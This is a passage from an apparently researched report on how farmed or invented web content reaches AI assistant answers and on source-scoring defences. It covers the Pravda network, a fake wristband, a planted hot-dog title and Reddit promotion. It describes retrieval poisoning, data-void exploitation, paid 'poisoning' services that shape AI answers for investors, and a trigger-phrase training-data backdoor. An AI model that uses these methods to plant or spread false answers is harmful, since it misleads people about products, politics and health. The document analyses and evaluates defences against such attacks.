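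The number of runs an audit needs depends on how far the most frequent first item leads the runner-up. When the lead was at least 40 percentage points, eight runs almost always identified the most frequent first item. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. A firm that checks its position once a week could easily mistake chance variation for the effect of a link campaign.

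Switching assistants usually changes the answer more than asking the same assistant again. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it. Therefore, a result from one assistant may not apply to another.

Sources also vary between runs. In the home internet study, the pages ChatGPT cited in two runs on the same day overlapped by only 15%. In Jiang and colleagues' data, more than 40% of the pages that ChatGPT considered for a question appeared in just one of 20 runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that ChatGPT's lists differed even when the search query and the cited domains were identical.

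Random variation can make a real relationship look weak. If an audit measures links accurately but citations unreliably, the correlation it finds is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the citation count}}$$

With a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Repeating the audit largely solves this. Chen and Koudas' counts over 90 days had a reliability of 0.90, which would reduce 0.6 only to 0.57. A weak correlation is therefore more informative when it comes from a large, repeated audit than from a single run.

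Repetition doesn't help with changes over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries about two months apart, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Across more than 230,000 prompts, Semrush saw ChatGPT's citations of Reddit and Wikipedia drop sharply in mid-September 2025. Links to those two sites can't have changed much so quickly, so the cause was presumably a change in ChatGPT or its search suppliers.

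### What a closed ranking hides

Even auditors who see the retrieved pages don't see how the search engine decided their order. ChatGPT's developer interface shows about 26 pages per question, and the model cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Chen and Koudas found that how well a page's text matched the query explained little of its rank. The rest could depend on links, clicks, freshness, agreements with publishers or something else, and different combinations of these could produce the same list.

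A correlation with links doesn't show that a search engine uses them, because the engine might use another signal that popular pages also have. An engine that does use links might also show no correlation. If it required a minimum level of link authority before it considered a page, every page in the list would have met that minimum, and links might no longer predict which of them ranked higher.

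Gemini's ranking is even harder to study, although its citations are more strongly related to links. Google's developer interface reports which sources Gemini used, but gives no ranked list of the pages it retrieved. When a well-linked page is missing from an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the search never returned it or the model read it and cited another.

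## Incidents in which farmed content reached AI answers

Incident reports start with content that somebody invented or mass-produced and look for it in AI answers, whereas audits work backwards from an assistant's citations. The four best-known cases are the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, a fictitious wristband on Chinese state television, a BBC reporter's invented hot-dog-eating title, and peptide sellers' posts on Reddit. Assistants repeated false content in the first three cases, but the Reddit evidence mainly shows that companies tried to influence AI answers. None of the four cases included a test of whether links affected the outcome.

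### The Pravda network

The Pravda sites (the name is Russian for "truth") republish material from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and Russian state media, machine-translated into dozens of languages. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, links the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network has published about six million articles since 2014, according to *Link by link* (2025) by ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation.

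The Pravda network became famous in March 2025 through a report from NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta.

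Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network's content was meant for AI models rather than people. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark is evidence that propagandists had thought of influencing AI models, but it doesn't establish what the network's owners intended.

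### Flooding or data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They gave each chatbot every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

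Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so most of the false answers weren't based on a cited Pravda page. Copilot produced a quarter of all the answers, so it must have cited the network in almost a third of its own, compared with an average of 8% across all answers.

Ten of the 13 prompts were about obscure claims, five of them taken from NewsGuard, and the other three were about claims that reputable media had widely debunked. All 34 citations came from the obscure prompts. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful flooding would have produced citations on all kinds of questions, so data voids are the better explanation.

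This is decent evidence that competing sources keep Pravda out of answers, although it rests on only three prompts. It is weaker evidence against deliberate flooding, because a network that translates almost everything will be the only source on thousands of minor stories without having to pick them. The team replies that an operation aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche topics, but machine translation costs so little that the network has little need to concentrate. Flooding can supply the page that an assistant then cites because of a data void.

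The team also criticizes NewsGuard for withholding its full prompts and coding rules, for choosing obscure prompts, and for counting repeated claims together with claims that chatbots flagged as false. The first criticism is serious because nobody can repeat the audit. The third seems inconsistent with the breakdown in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, where 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

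Later audits varied the questions much more. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, sometimes with loaded questions. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) studied answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) deliberately used claims that mainstream media had not covered.

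| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | The network's false claims | From ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war, neutral to hostile wording | 300 | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, but only two links were to Pravda |
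| GDI | Claims in data voids | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election | 18,263 | Pravda supplied 1% of citations to hostile-state sources |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives |

The rates aren't directly comparable, since repeating a claim differs from endorsing it, but the choice of questions probably explains most of the variation. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim found only on Russian state-aligned sites. Mistral Large sometimes answered with a plain yes and sometimes answered that it had found no evidence. Across GDI's whole test, 48% of the Mistral answers that repeated a claim presented it as true, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5.

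Data voids do not explain every case. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Answers in Russian cited such sources 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. Most of these sources were overt state media and institutions, so the finding provides little evidence about Pravda itself. But it suggests that an assistant can cite a propaganda outlet even when other coverage exists, at least in some languages.

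*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the American policy think tank FDD, notes that leading newspapers often block AI crawlers or charge for access, while state media is free to read. An event may therefore have excellent coverage that an assistant can't use.

None of these audits measured whether an answer changed anyone's beliefs. The clearest harm is to people who ask about an obscure claim and see it repeated as fact. They are probably a small minority, since Greene and Shapiro found that ordinary questions about Ukraine produced propaganda less often than questions based on propaganda claims.

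### Links to the network

ISD found 919 sites outside the network that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. On 81% of those pages, the writer treated the article as credible, and only 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among the sites with uncritical links. But more than three quarters of the 303 were commentary sites, a category that includes personal blogs. News organizations, fact-checkers, universities and nonprofits made up nearly 20%.

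DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that 922 were on the Russian edition, 580 on the Ukrainian one and only 133 on the English one. Wikipedia labels its outside links nofollow, so they may give the network little or no ranking credit, but they could still lead a crawler or a reader to it.

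The network's own links look more like an attempt at manipulation. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (Williams, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 100 Pravda sites. The analysis found clusters of sites that linked heavily to one another, and groups boosted by many small, low-quality sites. Both patterns suggest link farming.

No published evidence connects any of these links to a chatbot's answer. ISD asserts that links make search engines and language models more likely to show Pravda pages, even when the linking page disputes them, but it did not test this. DFRLab prompted several chatbots and got answers that used Pravda content, but it did not compare articles linked from Wikipedia with unlinked ones.

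ISD's list would allow a better test. Researchers could match each linked article with an unlinked one from the same Pravda site, published on the same day and about a similarly obscure subject, then ask assistants about both. A higher citation rate for the linked articles would be the first real evidence that links have an effect, though writers may have linked to the articles that were already easiest to find.

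Links could also matter in the crawls that supply training data. Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab suggests that the crawler had begun to assign the domain a higher value. This is plausible because links help determine how many pages Common Crawl fetches from a domain. But the site was also growing quickly and gave crawlers a directory of its pages, which could also help explain the increase. Common Crawl publishes its domain rankings, so someone could check whether the site's rank rose before the crawler began to fetch more of its pages.

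Even 40,000 pages would be only one in 50,000 of a two-billion-page crawl, and a model's developers may filter them out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out the Pravda network's domains. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned Pravda articles, because its test model, Llama 3.1, predates most of them. The model did complete, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times.

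DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models. It cites research in which 250 malicious documents made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Getting a model to repeat a false claim that other training text contradicts may take far more documents.

### The fictitious wristband and the GEO trade

In 2026, China Central Television broadcast a demonstration in which an industry insider made up a fitness-tracking wristband with impossible specifications. Software generated more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet.

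The demonstration shows that a small batch of articles can be enough to get a fictitious product into AI answers. The result is more impressive if the insider asked for the best wristbands in general, because the articles then beat real products. If he asked about a feature that only the fictitious product had, the articles had no competition and only filled a data void. A test of one product on two models is too small to establish a success rate. The demonstration did no direct harm, because nobody could buy the wristband.

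Chinese commentators call the abusive form of this practice "poisoning", and companies sell it. An executive at a leading GEO firm told Caixin that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors meet before earnings announcements. The vendors check what answers investors currently get from AI models, write content that favors the client's version, and place it on platforms the models draw on. Some also plant damaging material about competitors. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month.

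Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about a client's earnings will see the client's version. That figure is doubtful because answers to the same question vary between runs and between assistants, and no vendor can see what most investors asked or were told. Liu and colleagues' $14 campaign worked, but it promoted an invented technique with no competing coverage, whereas official filings and news reports already cover a listed company's earnings.

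If the service works for answers about earnings, the harm could be considerable, since investors could trade on false information about a company. Caixin's summary describes the sales method and the service's price, but does not mention any trade or share price that a planted answer changed.

The Chinese legal scholar Zhao Binghao told Caixin that the country's advertising and competition laws, written for traditional media, do not settle how to define GEO abuse, assign liability for it or penalize it. Zhao wants faster legislation, higher penalties and shared responsibility. Tencent has added several layers of filtering to its Yuanbao assistant, and Alibaba is testing a fact-checking feature in Qwen.

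### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, had heard that a blog post was enough to change what chatbots tell people. He published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which included results from an invented contest in South Dakota. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site "doesn't get a ton of traffic". ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then presented him as a champion.

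This is the clearest data void of the four. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data showed no measurable search interest in the topic. No legitimate page would rank journalists by how many hot dogs they eat, either. A single page was enough, without repetition or a link farm. Germain's site may have had some standing as the home page of a BBC journalist, but Guerra and colleagues' experiment suggests that an indexed page on a new site might have worked too.

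The invented title hurt nobody, but Germain's report also covered companies that used similar methods to promote cannabis gummies, hair transplant clinics and gold investments, where a false answer could lose someone money or harm their health. A page about hair transplants may not reach AI answers as easily as one about hot dogs, because clinics compete hard for those searches.

Google told the BBC that it was working on the problem and that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. The spam rate on unusual questions could be much higher than the 1% average this implies. Google has also said that about 15% of searches in 2025 were new to it. If all the spam fell on those searches, and AI Overviews appeared equally often on all searches, about one in 15 of their overviews would contain spam.

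PPC Land reports that Google's spam policies have explicitly covered its AI answers since May 2026. *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*, by the search marketing agency Truelogic, connects the change to a spam update that began on June 24. The update may have been the first to enforce wording Google had already published. Truelogic says Google has not explained how it will enforce the rule. A penalty may deter a business that depends on Google for customers, but it would do little to deter someone with a disposable website, and OpenAI doesn't have to apply it in ChatGPT.

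### Peptide sellers on Reddit

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said sellers had been secretly promoting their products there to reach AI search engines. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the moderators as saying that "companies are using us for AEO", or answer engine optimization, another name for GEO.

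The sellers' method depends on host-level authority, in this case the weight that assistants give to Reddit. According to Truelogic, forums and similar sites supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that research agents retrieved in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The moderators are well placed to recognize promotional posts, but less able to tell what the sellers wanted. Peptides had become extremely popular on the forum, so a seller would have had reason to advertise to its human readers anyway. The moderators' statement is also not evidence that any assistant recommended a particular seller. The closest experimental evidence is Zhang and colleagues' test of simulated comments about medical supplements.

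Because companies sell some of these peptides off-label or on the gray market, a recommendation based on a disguised advertisement could harm someone's health. The forum's ban now stops honest users from starting discussions of the subject. It covers only new posts, so any older promotions that the moderators missed could still turn up in searches.

### The growth of AI-written farms

DoubleVerify, an advertising measurement firm, found more than five times as many "AI slop" sites (sites full of low-quality AI-generated content) in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). Traffic to the sites quadrupled, so the average site probably lost visitors. Monthly requests for ads on such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

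DoubleVerify has a commercial interest in the problem because it helps advertisers avoid bad sites. Better detection could also explain some of the increase. The figures cover content farms funded by advertising, which may never appear in an AI answer.

Political operators can now produce pages just as easily. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined an influence campaign of 84 websites and found leaked instructions to a language model in articles on 50 of them. One article included a checklist confirming that it had talked about Putin positively. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* reports that an advertising firm working for the Israeli government set up a fake American think tank whose website published about 100 reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. The aim was reportedly to influence chatbots, but the number of reports is not evidence that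 it worked.

### Which signal each case depended on

| Case | Links | Host standing | Repetition | Absence of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda | Many, effect untested | Possible help from sites that link to it | Millions of articles, effect unclear | Strongest explanation for its citations |
| Wristband | No evidence | Unknown | More than ten articles | Depends on the question asked |
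| Hot-dog title | No evidence | Probably slight | None needed | Almost total |
| Peptides | No evidence | Central to the method | Many posts, effect unclear | Unlikely, since the topic is popular |

The lack of competing pages is the best-supported explanation, because controlled experiments with planted pages also support it. Experiments also suggest that the host site's standing matters, but the Reddit case adds little evidence for this because it doesn't show a changed answer. The effect of repetition is harder to judge, because the Pravda and wristband cases both involved it but neither shows whether a single article would have worked as well.

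Cases like these over-represent successes. If 1,000 sellers each planted a page and 20 got it into an answer, reporters would hear about some of the 20 and almost none of the other 980. Germain's test began with a tip that the method worked, and a television producer would be unlikely to run a story about a wristband that had not appeared in any AI answer.

Unusually, DFRLab's study of Common Crawl also describes failures. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content, built many of its pages so that the text loaded only when a browser ran a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it archived them as empty pages. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger got nearly 10,000 pages of one site into the archive in 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama 3.1 to reproduce any of them.

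Some successful attempts must also be missing from the record. Pravda attracted investigators because it was enormous, and Germain announced what he had done. A company that quietly placed three good articles about its own product would leave very little evidence.

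## Tests of defences that score the source

A search engine or assistant can score each source in advance and give low-scoring ones less weight, whatever an individual page claims. Many of these scores build on ideas from the early 2000s, when spammers were filling search results with link farms. To be useful as a defense, a score must be hard to forge or to borrow from someone else, and it should not shut out too many honest sites.

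### How TrustRank spreads trust

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) bases its version of seed-based trust on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam. If that is true, an expert needs to check only a few sites, and the links from those sites can then be used to identify other good ones.

The first step is to decide which sites the expert should check. Sites that lead to many others are the most useful, so the method reverses every link on the web and calculates PageRank on the result. A site does well on this "inverse PageRank" if it links to many sites that in turn link to many more. The expert works down the list and approves the good sites as seeds. Trust then spreads from them along links:

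$$t(v) = 0.85\sum_{u \to v}\frac{t(u)}{L(u)} + 0.15\,d(v)$$

Here *t*(*v*) is the trust score of site *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of links leaving site *u*. The value of *d*(*v*) is one divided by the number of seeds if *v* is a seed, and zero otherwise. Trust shrinks as it spreads, because each site passes on only 85% of its score, split equally among its links. A seed with five links passes 17% of its score to each linked site. If one of those sites also has five links, it passes about 3% of the seed's score to each site it links to.

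Gyöngyi and colleagues work through an example web of seven pages, four good and three spam. An expert checks three pages, approves two and rejects the third as spam. The rejected page still scores 0.13, slightly above one of the good pages, because an approved page links to it and the formula ignores the expert's rejections. A real search engine would presumably just delete the rejected page. Another good page scores zero because no page links to it.

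### The test on AltaVista's index

The researchers tested TrustRank on the full index of the AltaVista search engine from August 2003, which they grouped into 31 million sites. Spammers dominated the top of the inverse PageRank list. Many had copied the entire Open Directory, a huge human-edited list of websites, so they linked to almost everything. A site controls its own outgoing links, which makes this part of the method very easy to manipulate.

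To remove the copies, the researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major web directory. They checked the first 1,250 by hand and approved 178 as seeds. An identifiable organization, such as a university or government body, ran each seed, so its quality was less likely to decline.

For the evaluation, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, then drew 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable and 135 of those were spam. They sorted the sites again by TrustRank, into groups of the same sizes:

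- Almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second PageRank group were spam, and about half in the ninth and tenth groups.
- The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam.
- Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average.

TrustRank was much less useful as a cutoff further down the ranking. In its top ten groups, 86% of the sample sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups contained only 55% of the good sites. The researchers report that TrustRank ordered about 95% of pairs correctly among the 500 sample sites with the highest PageRank. This figure overstates TrustRank's accuracy, because their measure counts any pair of good sites or pair of spam sites as correct.

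One of the researchers judged every site himself, after learning from professional spam hunters. A more serious limitation is that the spammers had built their sites to beat the search engines of 2003 and had no reason to target TrustRank. The test therefore shows that TrustRank could clean up the top of an existing index, but not how well it would have worked once spammers began to seek links from trusted sites. They would have needed those links to rank, because a link farm cannot create trust of its own.

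The choice of seeds also favors some subjects. As Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, point out, the overall score is an average of the scores for each subject, weighted by its number of seeds:

$$t = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\,t_i$$

Here *m* is the total number of seeds, *m*ᵢ is the number for subject *i*, and *t*ᵢ is the score from those seeds alone. With 90 seeds about sports and 10 about image processing, trust from the sports seeds counts nine times as much. A spammer who fools one sports site could outrank honest image-processing sites. Wu and colleagues calculated a separate score for each subject and added them together. At best, this reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by 43.1% compared with TrustRank.

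### Spam mass, distrust and whole-site ranking

Spam mass is the share of a page's PageRank that disappears when the random surfer jumps only to known good pages. It should expose large farms more reliably than small ones. Suppose a farm has only 100 pages, and its target also has one outside link that delivers 17 times the average score. The target scores 108 times the average by the formula for farmed pages, but 61 times the average when the surfer jumps only to good pages. Its spam mass is 43%, so most of its score looks legitimate. Even an honest site has a spam mass of 100% if no chain of links leads to it from the known good pages.

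Search engines could also spread distrust backwards, from known spam to the sites that link to it. Only a site's outgoing links would count, so an attacker could not harm a rival by pointing spam links at it, but could still do so by posting a link to spam in the rival's comment section. Distrust would also spread to news sites that link to propaganda in order to expose it.

Another option is to rank whole sites instead of pages, so that links within a site no longer help. In the ordinary formula, 1,000 farm pages raise the target's PageRank by about 460 times the average score. If they are spread over ten sites and the search engine ranks only sites, the increase falls to 4.6 times the average. The spammer would have to buy more domains to make up the difference. Caverlee, Srivatsa and Liu describe a ranking of this kind, called SourceRank, in *Countering Web Spam Using Link-Based Analysis*.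 It also limits how much influence a hijacked page can pass on. They report strong resistance to manipulation on data from over 170 million pages, but their abstract gives no figures for the improvement.

Deciding what counts as one site is difficult. Counting every host name lets a spammer who owns one domain create thousands of sites for free, but counting only registered domains combines everyone who publishes on a free hosting service into one site. Gyöngyi and colleagues ran into this problem in their own sample and excluded 22 hosts of personal pages, because each had too many writers for them to call the whole host good or bad.

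### Predicting credibility from the web graph

In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built monthly maps of the web from Common Crawl, each with over 40 million domains and a billion links. They labeled about 660,000 domains as credible or not and trained models to predict these labels from the domains' links and text. The models that used links were graph neural networks, which describe each domain by a list of numbers and repeatedly mix in the numbers of linked domains.

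Their best model combined links and text from three months and got 85% of the labels right, compared with 56% for the best earlier method they tested. Links and text each helped, but links alone were almost useless a month later:

| What the model used | Trained and tested in October 2024 | Trained in October, tested in November | Trained and tested in November | Trained in November, tested in December |
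|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 71.9% | 73.3% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Links | 73.0% | 47.5% | 74.3% | 54.0% |
| Links and text | 81.4% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.2% |

Giving every domain the same label would have been right 59% of the time in November and 53% in December. Kondrup and colleagues blame the rapid turnover of links, since only 19% of the links they saw over three months were present in all three. The model's design may also have contributed, because the links-only version started with random numbers for each domain and could have learned patterns in them that meant nothing in the next month's map.

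The 85% figure is weak evidence about content farms, because 98% of the labeled domains came from collections of phishing sites (which imitate real sites to steal passwords) and legitimate sites for comparison. A model trained only on the misinformation labels got 47.1% right on the full test, which is worse than guessing. The label "not credible" evidently covers several problems that don't look alike.

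The test on 11,520 news domains is more relevant. The models predicted a score from 0 to 1 that combined six sets of expert ratings. Always guessing the average gave a typical error of 0.167. Using links reduced this to 0.128, using text to 0.118, and using the best combination to 0.107. That is a useful improvement, though the best model's largest single error was still over 0.5.

None of these experiments included an attacker who built links or rewrote text to fool the model. A farm could cheaply copy the style of a respectable news site, so the part of the model that is most stable from month to month may also be the easiest to fool.

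Researchers can also use networks other than hyperlinks. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a sharing network and, as a simple baseline, gives each domain the average reliability of its neighbors. The correlation between neighbors' reliability was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The reliability of a site's neighbors is therefore a weak clue on its own. It could also be easy to fake if an attacker can open accounts that share a farm's pages alongside those of respected newspapers.

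### Giving an assistant source ratings

An assistant can apply source ratings when it ranks documents, before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source. For example, if hospitals have a weight of 1 and anonymous forums 0.5, a forum post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 and ranks below a hospital page with a similarity of 0.7.

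In a test on 120 health documents, weighting documents by source raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. But the documents carried labels that identified the weak sources, and identifying them is the hardest part on the open web, where a weak source that calls itself a clinic might get the same weight as a real clinic.

A system can also learn sources' scores from experience. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises or lowers a source's score according to users' feedback on answers that drew on it. A blockchain can protect the record of scores from tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the feedback is honest. An attacker could vote for their own source from many accounts, and honest users may approve a false answer they can't check.

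Putting a list of trusted sites in the model's instructions appears to be a weak defence. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* while preparing an Icelandic question-and-answer service that used Google's Gemini models, before Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. The list raised the share of citations that went to the listed domains only from 12% to 21%.

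The service also answered 287 questions twice, once from the open web and once from about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013. Five experts flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed, usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the curated articles far less often, and only for being out of date. But the curated articles often lacked the information needed, and the model then declined to answer.

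If software enforced a strict allow-list, the model could not use sources outside it. An attacker would then have to get onto the list or publish on a listed site. The list would also have to cover every subject that people ask about, which would be hard in a language with about 370,000 speakers. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of such restrictions because a public body that chooses the permitted sources also controls what citizens can learn from its service.

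Expert ratings are harder to forge than links because the forger has to deceive a person, but they cover very little of the web. The 11,520 rated news domains amount to fewer than one in 3,000 of the domains in a *CrediBench* map.

### Age, authorship and signatures

Several other signals describe the source without using links:

| Signal | What forging it takes | Who can borrow it | Who loses unfairly |
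|---|---|---|---|
| Domain age | Waiting, or buying an old domain | A new owner | Every new site |
| Expert rating | Deceiving a reviewer | Guest authors and advertisers | Sites nobody has reviewed |
| Allow-list | Getting a site onto the list | Anyone who can post on a listed site | Every unlisted site |
| Verified authorship | Stealing an identity | Ghostwriters who pay for a byline | People who must stay anonymous |
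| Signed provenance | Stealing a publisher's key | Anyone whose work the publisher signs | Publishers without the software |

Spammers who plan ahead can acquire aged domains cheaply. At $10 a year each, registering 1,000 domains and leaving them unused for two years would cost $20,000. Checking domain age probably stops careless spammers, who need results within a week.

Verified authors risk their reputations when they publish false claims. A doctor whose name appears on false medical claims could lose their career, whereas a content farm that uses invented doctors can make up another one. But verification confirms only who the author is. A verified doctor writing about lawn care may know nothing about it, or may have been paid to put their name on someone else's article.

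To create a digital signature, the publisher's software calculates a short code from the text and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this text. The check fails if even one word of the text has changed.

The signature proves where a page came from, but not that its claims are true. Thomas Germain did write the article that falsely called him a hot-dog-eating champion, so his signature on it would have been valid. A content farm can also sign a million pages for almost nothing.

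Signatures could still help against impersonation and repetition. An imitator with a similar web address could not produce the original publisher's signature. Software could also combine copies of a claim from the same signer before the model read them. This would address a weakness Schuster and colleagues found, in which models changed their answers when one user repeated a claim. It would not stop a farm that used a different key for each copy, unless the system trusted only keys it had checked.

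### Old domains and open platforms

A spammer who can't earn a good score can take over a domain that already has one. If the owner lets the registration expire, the next buyer may inherit the domain's links, age and any place on an allow-list. Wu and colleagues warn that even a seed may be an expired domain that now belongs to a spammer. They propose filtering out seeds with low scores, but a newly captured domain could still have all its old links and so a high score.

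A search engine could instead reset a site's authority when its registration lapses or its content changes completely. This would catch the simplest takeovers with little harm to honest owners, who rarely do both at once. It would miss a buyer who acquires the company behind a website and keeps the old articles online.

An attacker can post on an open publishing platform without buying anything, and live experiments have shown that new posts on such platforms can appear in AI answers within days. TrustRank has no defence against this if it scores whole hosts, because the platform has genuine links from trusted sites. Scoring individual pages would help, since a new post starts with few links of its own, but it would again allow link farms made of many pages on one host, which scoring whole hosts was meant to stop.

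### Rented sections and the European Commission

Reputable sites also rent out space. A newspaper might let a marketing company run a coupon section on its domain, and the coupon pages then benefit from links the newspaper earned through its journalism. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) describes site reputation abuse as publishing third-party content on a host mainly to exploit the host's ranking signals.

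Google introduced a policy against this in 2024 and enforced it through manual actions against the offending section. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports one apparent effect. A German search for coupon codes had shown many news websites, but their third-party pages then vanished from the top results. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned publishers that moving such pages to another part of the same domain might count as an attempt to evade the rules and lead to broader penalties.

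Publishers complained that the policy put them at a systematic disadvantage in search results and reduced their advertising income, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). They also accused Google of distorting competition. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of the largest technology companies and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission believed the policy interfered with a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported in May, when Google was offering to change the policy.

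Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions for site reputation abuse have had no effect since August 30, 2026 on searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the section concerned separately, so that over time it ranks independently of the rest of the site. Manual actions still apply outside the area. Eligible sites can now take disputes to mediation if Google has already reconsidered the manual action at their request.

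Google defended the policy as protection against a practice that harms search quality, and said applying the EU law too broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats. The Commission's spokesman welcomed what he called the policy's "repeal". The Commission will now monitor whether the new version complies with the law, according to the Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune as *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026).

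Separation seems the better remedy in principle. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that demotion lowers a page's ranking, while separation removes the authority the page borrowed from its host site. After separation, a coupon section that readers find useful could still build its own reputation. The complaints about lost income don't show whether the demotions were unfair, because a section that had depended on borrowed authority would lose income under either remedy. How well separation works will depend largely on how quickly and consistently Google separates sections, and Google has given no timetable.

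The change also creates a rare chance to measure host-level authority in AI answers. A publisher that has received a penalty notice could work with researchers to ask Google's assistants the same questions every week from Berlin and Boston. If citations of the coupon pages fell in Boston but not in Berlin, the penalty would probably be affecting AI answers. If they later fell in Berlin too, separation would be a likely cause, though the researchers would need to compare the results with those for similar sections without penalties.

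### Scoring sections or authors

Google's European remedy amounts to scoring sections of a site instead of whole hosts. This works when a section has a clear boundary, such as its own folder, but less well when a newspaper mixes paid articles into its news pages or when millions of people post side by side on one platform.

For those platforms, a search engine could score each author. A simple rule would combine the author's own record with a starting score for people who have none:

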